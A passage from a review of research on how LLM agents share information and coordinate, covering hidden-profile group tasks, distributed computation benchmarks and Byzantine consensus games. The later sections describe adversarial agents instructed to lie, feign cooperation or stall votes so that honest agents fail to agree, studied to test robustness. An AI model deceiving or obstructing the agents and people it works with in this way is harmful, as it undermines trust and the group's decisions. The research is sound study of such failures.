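the information that the counsellor's approach adds about what the other person will feel next. They corrected it for the tendency of conversations to get happier towards the end whatever anyone says. The link was weak even in real chats, at 0.039 bits, but it was weaker still in scripts by GPT-4o, at 0.007. Explicit instructions to make the speakers react to each other raised it only to 0.013. The researchers repeated this with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of them closed even 15% of the gap. A script by a current model can therefore have a believable ending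 without showing how one person's words affect another, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train counsellors on it.

Models can also be too agreeable when they play people as separate agents, rather than writing a whole script. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers of an automated airline or shop assistant with 31 models playing the same customers. The simulated customers supplied all their details at the start and seldom complained about mistakes, so the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The models also rated the assistant too highly. GPT-5.1, for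 example, overrated its human-likeness by 55% of the scale.

Goal scores in Sotopia have become hard to interpret. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), GPT-4o scored 9.12 and GPT-6 Astra 9.75, but the thirteen models tested differed more in how often they achieved an outcome that could be checked. GPT-4o scored 6.54 as a separate agent in the experiment by Shangguan and colleagues, so scores from different studies cannot be compared directly. Scores also depend on the partner. On Sotopia's hard scenarios, *SocialRL* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 8.77 when it talks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but 6.95 when it talks to another copy of itself. In 2023, weak partners lowered stronger models' scores because the conversation broke down, whereas GPT-5.5 does better with a weak partner, perhaps because the partner gives in.

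YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *SOTOPIA-TOM* by checking which facts reach whom. They gave three to five agents in a workplace different facts, told them who was likely to know what, and let them send public or private messages. In one of the 160 scenarios, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan redundancies without revealing who is on protected leave. Agents receive a combined score for sharing needed facts, asking for missing ones, doing so quickly and keeping secrets. GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, with 0.62 out of 1 when prompted to consider what the others knew and wanted, and 0.53 without that prompt.

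Asking was the weakest skill for nearly every model. GPT-5 scored at most 0.29 on it, and across all the models 80% of the failures were questions that an agent never asked, rather than ones it sent to the wrong colleague or channel. These scores probably make the agents look worse than they were, because they don't count facts that colleagues volunteer. GPT-5 scored more than 0.92 for speed in the same runs, so it must usually have received much of what it needed early without asking. Not asking is still risky in a team, because colleagues may not volunteer a fact if they don't realise that it matters.

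## Pairs and small groups that must pool what they know

Researchers test whether agents volunteer the facts their colleagues need. They use tasks that have one right answer and give nobody a reason to withhold information.

### The same number of words in more turns

Eisenstein and colleagues built MT-PingEval, a set of five two-player games, around private information that is hard to put fully into words. In one game, each player sees a different position from the same chess game, and the pair must work out which came first. In another, each player has a table of acquaintances, with details such as employer and star sign, and they must find the one person who appears in both tables. In two others, one player describes a picture so that the other can pick it out of a set. In the last, the pair must answer a question about two photographs, but each player sees only one.

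Each player could write 128 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100 words. The researchers spread this allowance over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With two turns, one player sends a single long message and the other answers straight away. With 16, each message is about a dozen words long, but the players can ask questions and correct each other.

More turns should never hurt an ideal pair. Let *V*(*t*) be the best average score that any pair could reach with *t* turns and the same total allowance. Then

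*V*(2) ≤ *V*(4) ≤ *V*(8) ≤ *V*(16),

because the players could always cut the long message into pieces and send them one at a time, ignoring the replies. If the most useful thing to say depends on what the partner has, they should do better with more turns.

Real models mostly gained nothing from extra turns. Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o and two small open models on 1,000 examples of each game. On the question about two photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16 when it could reason privately before each message. Without private reasoning, its score rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so reasoning and dialogue may partly substitute for each other. In the two picture-description games, every model did worse with more turns.

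The main reason was that the models tended to end dialogues early. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 16 turns to identify a photograph but used fewer than four on average, even though players were prompted to keep talking until they were sure. The guesser therefore chose based on about two very short messages.

In the game of finding a shared acquaintance, scores rose with the number of turns because players got more guesses, not because they searched cleverly. They usually proposed one person per turn until they got lucky or ran out of turns. A simple program that names a random person each turn did better over 16 turns than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

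Excessive politeness does not seem to explain the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro often apologised needlessly at chess, but both Gemini 2.5 models were much more likely to accept a partner's suggested answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Newer Gemini Flash models show similar trends. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved at chess when more turns also meant more words in total, but even then it did not improve consistently in the picture games.

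People playing a similar photograph game by voice succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models, using about 60 words per game in total. The comparison is rough, because people had no word limit and the right picture was always in their set, but they chose from about twice as many pictures. Their conversations were full of "okay" and "um" and carried less content per word than the models' messages. However, people stayed on the same subject from one turn to the next more than all but one of the models did. This suggests that people did better by choosing well what to say next rather than by putting more into each message.

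### Asking, telling and guessing

Agents can make up for missing facts by asking for them, by relying on their partner to volunteer them or by trial and error. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares all three in a version of the logic problems known as Einstein puzzles. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and must put objects into the right bins at its four corners. Each can reach only its own side and the middle. Each also has only some of the rules, such as that two objects belong in the same row. On each turn an agent can move an object, tell its partner a rule or ask about an object.

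The researchers trained small open models to play four versions of the game, which allowed telling, asking, both or neither. Agents that could ask could also answer questions. Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step, solved 59% of games when it could do both, 57% when it could only ask and 37% when it could only tell. In the telling version, 79% of the rules that agents passed on were redundant. Agents had to guess which rules their partner needed, because the partner could not ask.

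A high team score does not prove that the members shared what they knew. The highest scores came from agents that could not communicate. The same model, trained to act without step-by-step reasoning, solved 85% of games this way. Peng and colleagues think that it had memorised which moves usually work. It also benefited from trial and error, since a failed placement can reveal information.

Agents did better in every version when a program checked their proposed moves against the rules of the table, the earlier messages and the logical consequences of the known rules. The agents proposed four moves at a time, and the program took the first valid one. This raised Llama 3.1's score from 59% to 89% in the version where agents could both ask for and give information.

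Peng and colleagues then had 30 people play 12 games each with the trained agents. People succeeded in 92% of games with an agent that could both ask for information and give it, and in 91% with a silent agent, taking about 19 moves with both. With an agent that could only give information, they succeeded in 78%. Games with the silent agent had nearly twice as many rejected placements, and people found it more confusing. They tried to communicate with it about three times a game, as often as they did with the agent that answered. Someone choosing an agent to work with people would not see these problems from the success rate alone.

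### When an agent can simply send everything

Agents don't need this skill when everything they know fits easily into a message. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), one agent knows which shape belongs in each position, the other knows the colour of each shape, and both must complete the whole puzzle. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 agents solved every puzzle, from three pieces to 20, usually in two turns, by sending their partners all their information.

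Older models tended to exchange one piece of information at a time or to ignore each other's messages. GPT-4o solved 80% of the five-piece puzzles but only 17% of the 20-piece ones. Claude 3.5 solved 67% of five-piece puzzles without feedback, 87% when the game told each agent which of its own positions were wrong, and only 37% when the game also listed the partner's mistakes. An agent couldn't see its partner's puzzle, so it may not have known what to do with the list.

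These puzzles are also an easy case because the program repeated the instructions, the original clues and the current state of the puzzle at every turn, so the agents did not have to remember anything.

### Instructions that a partner can use

Sending everything they know is harder for agents when they have to describe a three-dimensional object. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a game in which three "directors" each see one side of a Lego structure and tell a "builder", who sees none of the sides, what to do. The researchers judged the directors' instructions by the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation: say what is true, stay relevant, give as much information as necessary but no more, and be clear.

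They turned the maxims into a formal condition. Let *U* be the set of claims in an instruction, *D* what the director knows about the finished structure and *W* what is already true on the board. The builder can fully act on the instruction if every claim in *U* is also in *D*, at least one is not yet in *W*, and

|*U* ∩ *D*| / |*U* ∪ (*D* \ *W*)| = 1,

where the bars count the claims in a set, and *D* \ *W* is what the director knows that is not yet true on the board. If a red and a blue block are missing and the director mentions only the red one, the ratio is ½. This is a strict standard, since the builder places one block at a time and could make good use of the incomplete instruction.

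The theory predicts that false or irrelevant instructions will make moves fail however capable the builder is, but that a capable builder may still understand instructions that are too long or unclear. The results broadly match this. False descriptions did the most harm, followed by irrelevant instructions, such as those from directors who kept asking for changes to a side that was already complete. Long-winded instructions did less harm. Giving two instructions at once, the researchers' test of unclear speech, made almost no difference.

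The study also tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from dividing the information. In 20 turns, a single GPT-4.1-mini builder that could see all three sides completed a further 62% of the structure. A team of a builder and three directors, all of whom could see everything, added 10%. When each director saw only one side and the builder saw none, the team added 6%. Most of the loss therefore appeared when the agents had to work through instructions, even though they could all still see everything. But the single builder also received three legal moves each turn, drawn from the finished structure, so its score is a poor measure of what a lone agent can do with the same facts.

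### The hidden profile

In these games, the players know that their partner has different information. Members of real teams may not realise this, and the facts they all share may point to the wrong answer. Social psychologists have studied this situation since the 1980s with a task called the hidden profile, in which a group can identify the right option only by combining its members' private facts. Groups of people often fail because they neglect facts that only one member knows.

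*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts the method for LLM agents in HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate their village after heavy rain.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | A bridge over the river leads to West City |
| Everyone | A tunnel leads to East Town |
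| Everyone | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill |
| Everyone | Hotels in West City are ready and have supplies |
| Everyone | East Town offers shelter and volunteers |
| Everyone | North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy |
| Everyone | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Leader 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Leader 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
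| Leader 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Leader 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

North Hill looks like the worst choice on the shared facts, and each private fact does little to change that by itself. The high river is not a serious problem unless the dam is about to release water, in which case the bridge will flood. The truck seems to help East Town unless a leader also knows about the fire, which has trapped the truck and closed the tunnel. The leaders need all four facts to rule out both towns. The driveway to North Hill is still open, so North Hill is the right answer.

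The leaders discuss the choice for up to 15 rounds and then vote. Nobody tells them that their information differs. The score is the share of agents that vote for the right option, and the full-information baseline is the same model's score when it has all the facts and votes without discussion.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups scored 30.1% on average, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups scored 55.0%. Discussion did not change GPT-5 Nano's score, and groups of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower than the same model alone with all the facts. A model's score with all the facts was therefore a poor predictor of how well it worked in a group.

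### Larger groups

GPT-4.1 did worse in larger groups. The last column of the table below roughly estimates what would happen if each private fact had an 80% chance of being shared, regardless of group size.

| Agents | Tasks | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Chance that every fact comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 58 | 7% | 32% | 41% |
| 5 | 5 | 12% | 18% | 33% |
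| 6 | 5 | 9% | 28% | 26% |
| 7 | 5 | 2% | 2% | 21% |

Li and colleagues conclude that adding agents makes the failure worse. But each extra agent also brings an extra private fact, as *Proxifield* (2026), a later study that uses the same tasks, makes explicit. Most of the tasks were designed so that a group needs all of these facts to identify the answer. If each fact is shared with probability *p*, independently of the others, a group of *N* has them all with probability *pᴺ*. When *p* is 0.8, this falls from 51% for three agents to 21% for seven, even though each agent is just as likely to share its fact. Part of the decline therefore comes from the larger number of facts. The groups of seven did much worse than 21%, but they had only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Measuring the effect of team size requires a test that keeps the number of facts fixed.

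### People on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted online for 15 minutes. Each person earned a dollar for the right answer and another if the whole group got it right.

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

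GPT-4.1 was better than people at finding the answer when given all the facts, but worse at pooling facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between ignorance and full information for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

Not all LLM groups share less than human groups do. On what appear to be the same three tasks, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9%, more than twice the human groups' score, while groups of GPT-5 Mini scored zero. A researcher who used GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for people would underestimate how well human groups perform, while one who used Gemini 2.5 Flash would greatly overestimate it. The exact human figures are also uncertain because they come from only three tasks and 24 groups.

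### Where the facts get lost

A group can fail because nobody mentions a crucial fact or because its members hear the fact and don't use it. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its information in the first round. On a sample of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them.

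This also helps answer the earlier question of whether groups fail because models handle long conversations badly. The groups did almost perfectly even though each agent received the disclosed facts through its colleagues' messages rather than in a single prompt, so the conversation is not the main obstacle for tasks of this size.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The sample was the three tasks that people had also done plus 15 chosen at random, yet the scores without disclosure were far below the averages for the whole benchmark, which were about 34% for GPT-4.1 and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 15 tasks may have been unusually hard, or something else about the set-up may have differed. The gain on a typical task is probably still large, but smaller than the jump from 3.7% suggests.

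Making one agent summarise the discussion after each round helped much less, since a summary cannot include what nobody has mentioned. GPT-4.1 scored 24.1% with a summariser, though Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.3%. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. On the three tasks that people also did, GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised the score to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

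In the transcripts, agents in weaker groups quickly endorsed one another's first suggestion ("I agree—let's choose East Town"), which may explain why they did worse. Agents in stronger groups remarked when a colleague's fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew. The prompt may have made sharing harder by limiting each message to one or two sentences. But a message could still hold one private fact, so the limit alone doesn't explain why so many facts went unshared over 15 rounds. This failure also differs from the one in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, in which agents withheld information even when others asked for it.

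The hidden profile also shows why agents cannot just compare conclusions. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) discusses a minimal form of communication in which agents exchange only the actions they propose. If all four village leaders propose East Town, their proposals won't mention the dam or the fire, and each leader will become more confident in the wrong answer. The paper suggests that agents need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others.

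### How far the tasks can be trusted

GPT-4.1 generated 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own facts, before any discussion. The researchers wrote three more tasks and adapted five from studies of people, for a total of 65.

The filter makes sure that the tasks are solvable and that a single agent can't guess the answer, but it also guarantees GPT-4.1 a high baseline on most of the benchmark. The difference between 30.1% and 80.7% therefore partly reflects the choice of tasks. Another model may find some of the stories ambiguous, or may not be misled by one that fooled GPT-4.1. The shared facts are also designed to mislead. In ordinary work, shared facts often support the right decision, and a team that overlooks a private fact may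 still decide well. HiddenBench is therefore good at finding a weakness but can't show how often it matters in practice.

In practice, team members also often know each other's roles. A network engineer talking to a hardware engineer has good reason to expect that the other has different evidence. The agents in HiddenBench had no such clue. Their scores improved after a simple warning, which suggests that they stayed silent partly because they didn't know there was anything to share.

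### Procedures for discussion

Making agents disclose everything they know works well with a handful of facts, but it would be impractical if each agent had a thousand documents. Li and colleagues tried a shorter procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Then each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% with this procedure, up from 3.7% on the same 18 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.7%, and the smaller Flash-Lite rose from 4.3% to 74.3%.

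Nobody tells the agents which of their facts are private, so it is not obvious why this works so well. In the evacuation task, each leader has eight facts and would mention two to four of them. If the leaders chose at random, each private fact would have at most a 50% chance of being mentioned, and all four would be mentioned at most one time in 16. The agents must therefore choose much better than chance. Asking for a reason against the leading option probably helps, since the private facts count against it.

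Instructing some agents to disagree is a less reliable remedy. With one dissenter in a group of four, GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. A dissenter can keep a group from agreeing too quickly, but it can also disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) takes a more elaborate approach, using a controller that directs the discussion but never answers the question itself. After every message, each agent gives its estimate of how likely each answer is. The controller then chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask for. It can ask the agent that disagrees most with the group to explain its view or challenge the leading answer, or ask the agent that has spoken least for new evidence.

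One of the warning signs that the controller uses is a score for premature consensus,

*P* = *p*(1 − *G*),

where *p* is the group's average confidence in the leading answer and *G* is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much new evidence the last message contained. The controller counts this score only early in the discussion, when *p* is above 0.7 and *G* is below 0.3. If the village leaders are 90% sure of East Town after a message that added nothing new, *P* is 0.9, and the controller would probably ask for a challenge.

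On HiddenBench, the best version of the controller, which follows fixed rules, averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% for ordinary discussion in which the agents take turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 43% with ordinary discussion and 100% with the controller. So even a recent model often fails on hidden profiles in unguided discussion, but a better procedure can remove the problem without a better model.

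For 11 of the 12 models, the controlled groups matched or beat single agents that had all the facts. The baseline was low for the weaker models. Qwen3-4B, a small model, got only 37% right when it had all the facts, and 73% in a group under the rule-based controller. The single agents also voted without discussion, whereas the groups used many more model calls and were repeatedly prompted to look for contrary evidence. A fairer comparison would let a single agent reconsider the facts as many times.

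Consilience also has a narrow statistical guarantee. Before the discussion moves on, the system tries each possible instruction on a copy of the discussion and measures which one improves it most. The guarantee limits how far the controller's choice is likely to fall short of the best available instruction at each step. It is based on a score for how well the discussion is going, not on whether the final answer is right. On the same 12 models, the rule-based controller averaged 82% accuracy without these trials and 83% with them, so nearly all the benefit came from asking the right agent for the right thing. Of the four kinds of instruction, removing the one that brings in agents who have said little lowered average accuracy the most.

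The gain was smaller on a second set of tasks about group travel, which Babu and colleagues generated with an LLM. Ordinary discussion scored 50%, and the best controller scored 67%. Single agents with all the facts scored only 37%, so part of the difficulty on these tasks was using the evidence, not just getting agents to share it.

No single procedure is likely to suit every kind of task. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared single agents with pairs whose members each saw half of the problem, on 32 tasks and 11 models. Prompts aimed at particular stages of the collaboration closed part of the gap between single agents and pairs, but the stage that caused the most trouble varied by kind of task. A rule that makes everyone speak would help the village leaders, who kept true facts to themselves. It would do less for the Lego directors, who spoke at every turn but sometimes described the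 blocks wrongly.

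## Larger networks that must compute or agree

The four village leaders in HiddenBench could have told each other everything in a few sentences. A hundred agents that each hold a list of numbers have far more to exchange, so the amount they must send matters. Communication complexity, a field the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies how little they can send and still get the right answer.

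### What the agents have to send

Suppose *N* agents each hold a list of *k* numbers and want to find the largest number overall. One agent can act as collector. The others send it the largest number on their lists, and it compares these with its own numbers and reports the largest back. This takes *N* − 1 messages in each direction, or 198 in total for 100 agents, and each message contains one number regardless of *k*.

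A running total also needs few messages, but it can take longer. The lists now form one long sequence, and each agent has to know the sum of everything before its part. If the first two lists add up to 5 and 3, the first agent sends 5 to the second, which adds 3 and sends 8 to the third. A chain of 100 agents needs only 99 messages, but each agent must wait for the one before it, so the last agent gets its number after 99 rounds.

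The agents can save time by adding their subtotals in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) shows that *w* agents can process a sequence of *n* items this way in roughly *n*/*w* + log₂ *w* steps. For 1,000 items, that is about 103 steps with 10 agents, 17 with 100 and 11 with 1,000, so extra agents soon stop saving much time. Some tasks, such as finding the boss of George's friend, gain no speed because the agents must identify the friend before anyone can look up the boss.

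Sorting requires much more communication, because any number may belong anywhere in the final order. If every agent has to report the whole sorted list, each needs the (*N* − 1)*k* numbers it doesn't hold. If 100 agents hold ten numbers each, they must receive 99,000 numbers in total. A collector could reduce the number of messages, but each reply would have to contain the entire list.

Agents can follow efficient schemes like these if someone designs the scheme for them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B agents fixed roles and rules about who sends what to whom, then had them decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an even number of ones. The pairwise scheme was more accurate than a majority vote among agents that each saw the whole string, especially on long strings. This result doesn't show whether agents can find a good scheme by themselves.

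### Silo-Bench

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, one agent can collect a short summary from each of the others, as in finding a maximum. At the middle level, agents mostly need information from their neighbours in a sequence, as in computing a running total. At the hardest level, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting.

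The groups had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, all running on the same open-weight model. Each agent received an equal share of the data, and larger groups had more data in total. Depending on the version, the agents could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files for up to 100 rounds. The prompt sometimes suggested that they might choose a coordinator, but nobody assigned roles. The success rate is the share of agents that submitted the exact answer.

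| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 36.9% | 16.9% | 8.2% |
| Easiest level | 62.0% | 27.4% | 20.7% |
| Middle level | 35.1% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Hardest level | 11.7% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Groups of 2 | 61.2% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Groups of 100 | 18.1% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three, scored 93% on finding the maximum, 69% on the running total and 24% on sorting. This order is consistent with the theory, but communication isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. Within the easiest level, DeepSeek scored 100% on finding the majority vote and 6% on a checksum that combines numbers bit by bit, although both need about the same number of messages. The agents could only communicate, wait and submit an answer, with no calculator or way to run code, so the benchmark also tests mental arithmetic.

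The best way of communicating varied by model. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40%) and GPT-OSS with direct messages (20%). Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

To measure the cost of dividing the data, they also gave all of it to a single agent. If *S*₁ is the single agent's success rate and *Sₙ* is the rate of a group of *N* agents with the same amount of data, the relative loss is

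1 − *Sₙ*/*S*₁.

On the easiest tasks, pairs of GPT-OSS agents scored 82% and a single agent scored 97%, a relative loss of 15%. On the hardest tasks, pairs scored 41% and a single agent scored 80%, a relative loss of 49%. Groups of 50 scored zero on the hardest tasks, though a single agent with the same data scored only 27%.

The exact losses are uncertain because the published figures conflict. Pairs of GPT-OSS agents average 62% over the three levels in the comparison with a single agent, but the same model's general average for pairs is 34%. The single agent did better either way, but if the lower figure is right, pairs lost about 61% of its score rather than 31%.

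### Missing data or faulty arithmetic

Liu and colleagues argue that the agents gather the information they need but fail to combine it. Part of their evidence is a second score that gives credit for partly correct answers. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek's partial score was 88%, compared with 62% for exact answers. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never got the exact answer but earned partial scores of 8% to 16%.

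On the easiest tasks, a high partial score shows that agents had much of the information, but not that they had all of it. The score counts every agent whose answer is within some tolerance of the truth, and an agent that averaged 99 of 100 lists would probably come very close without seeing the last one.

The logs are more informative. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, roughly half of which had failed.

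| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent submitted before it had enough data | 112 |
| Agents submitted different answers | 90 |
| An agent had all the data but computed the wrong answer | 86 |

Many runs had more than one of these problems. In one group of 100 agents, an agent submitted after hearing from only 28 and answered 208 instead of 114. In another run, an agent that had received everything answered 619 instead of 620. The clearest cases of a failure to combine information are the 41 runs that had a calculation error but no early submission. Stopping too soon was more common than this failure.

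By contrast, the groups in the experiment by Li and colleagues nearly always found the right answer once every agent had disclosed its facts. But those agents only had to weigh a handful of short facts and choose one of a few options. In Silo-Bench, an agent may have to process 100 lists and give an exact answer, so a single mistake makes it wrong. Li and colleagues also made their agents disclose their facts, whereas the agents in Silo-Bench had to decide for themselves when they had heard enough. They often misjudged this even though, unlike the village leaders, they knew that nobody could solve the task alone.

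The single agent in Silo-Bench is a better comparison, because it has all the data that a group would have after full disclosure. On the hardest tasks, GPT-OSS scored 80% with the data of two agents but only 10% with the data of 100. This suggests that the model combines small amounts of data well, which agrees with HiddenBench, and that most of a pair's loss comes from the exchange. With 100 agents' data, combining it correctly is too hard for the model even without any conversation, although all 100 shares, at an average of about 300 tokens each, would usually have fitted into the 128,000 tokens that the model can read at once.

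Large groups also communicated too little for some tasks. DeepSeek agents in groups of 100 received an average of about 14 messages each. That is plenty for finding a maximum through a collector, but far too few for sorting unless agents also forward each other's lists.

The agents often found a sensible pattern of communication. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the maximum, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which acted as the collector. For the running total, they wrote mostly to their neighbours but sent some unnecessary messages to others. On the hardest tasks, however, no group with a central agent succeeded, compared with 33% of groups without one. Liu and colleagues think the central agent had too much data to handle. This is plausible, but the finding is only a correlation, and central agents may have emerged mainly in groups that were already struggling.

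Giving DeepSeek agents a round to discuss strategy before they exchanged data raised their score from 11.5% to 17.8% on the hardest tasks and from 39.9% to 47.2% on those of middle difficulty. The lack of a plan therefore explained some of the failures, but most remained.

Newer models still work better when someone else divides the work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agents on programming. Teams that organised themselves had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with preassigned work. Agents in the self-organised teams wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work or started on a function before the parts it depended on were ready. These agents could all see the shared files, so their trouble came more from not agreeing on who would do what than from missing information.

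### Agreeing on a value

Sometimes a group only has to agree, and it doesn't matter on what. In a consensus game, each agent proposes a value, and the honest agents succeed if they all end up with the same one. Some agents may be Byzantine, meaning that they can behave arbitrarily, including by lying to prevent agreement. In some coordination games, as in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a Byzantine agent announces that it will cooperate and then doesn't.

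The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which examines how generals can agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second says the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders, so he must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who really did hear "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

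A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what the commander ordered, and then follows the majority of the three reports. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two still see a majority for the true order. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and see the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, a method that guarantees agreement among *N* agents, of which *B* are Byzantine, exists only if

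*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

Tolerating two traitors therefore requires at least seven agents. The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, because a commander who gives conflicting orders then leaves proof of it.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) turns this into a game for LLM agents. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposes a number, gives a reason and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement is valid if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent benefits from choosing one number over another.

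With no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of games ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 47% in groups of four and 33% in groups of 16. Yet this version of the game is easy, because everyone sees the same proposals and the agents could agree after one round if each adopted, say, the lowest number. The agents had the information and goodwill they needed, but no common rule for choosing a number.

When the prompt warned that there might be Byzantine agents, although there were none, the larger of the two models reached a valid agreement in 59% of games. Without the warning, it did so in 75% and took half as long. The warning may have made the agents more suspicious, but the prompt was also contradictory. One part required all agents to propose the same value, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the stricter rule would wait for a Byzantine agent to agree,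 which might never happen.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four real adversaries to a group of eight honest agents. Valid agreement became rarer still, mostly because games ran out of time. The honest agents seldom stopped with different numbers or settled on a number that none of them had started with. This is partly because the adversaries knew they would win if time ran out, and their instructions said that voting to continue was usually the best choice. With four adversaries, stopping takes eight of 12 votes, so if every adversary votes to continue, one hesitant honest agent is enough to keep the game going. The study therefore shows that adversaries can easily stall such groups, but it is weak evidence that the groups can resist deception.

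The 41.6% also can't be applied to LLM agents in general, because the experiment used only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which reached valid agreement in 16% and 67% of games without adversaries. Larger models from 2025 did much better in a simpler game. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks of 4 to 16 agents could agree on either 0 or 1, with no adversaries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 99% of the time. But these agents had only two values to choose from, rather than as many as 16, and could succeed without reading any messages if they all happened to prefer 1.

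### Filtering out extreme proposals

Computer scientists already have methods for reaching agreement despite traitors, and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested whether one of them would help LLM agents. Before an honest agent sees the other agents' proposals, a program removes the *B* lowest and the *B* highest.

Suppose two of seven agents are adversaries. The honest agents propose 21, 23, 24, 26 and 27, and the adversaries propose 48 and 49. The average of all seven numbers is about 31, which is higher than any honest proposal. The filter removes the two lowest numbers, 21 and 23, and the two highest, 48 and 49, which leaves 24, 26 and 27. If every honest agent chooses the middle number, they all agree on 26.

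The adversaries cannot push the remaining numbers outside the honest range. If a remaining number were higher than every honest proposal, that number and the two higher ones the filter removed would all have to come from adversaries, but there are only two adversaries. The same argument rules out a remaining number lower than every honest proposal.

Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. By the classical condition, such a group should tolerate up to seven adversaries, but without the filter it often failed with far fewer. In one set of ten games per setting, unfiltered groups agreed in 10% of games with two adversaries and 30% with four, while filtered groups agreed in every game in both settings. With six adversaries, unfiltered groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

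This is a good answer to the pessimistic reading of *Can AI Agents Agree?* because it shows that a simple program can supply the rule the agents lacked. It is weaker evidence about the agents' own abilities. In another test, the filter removed six numbers from each end even though there were no adversaries, and agreement rose from 60% to 100%. That left the agents with only about three numbers from the middle of the range, so the filter had already removed most of the disagreement.

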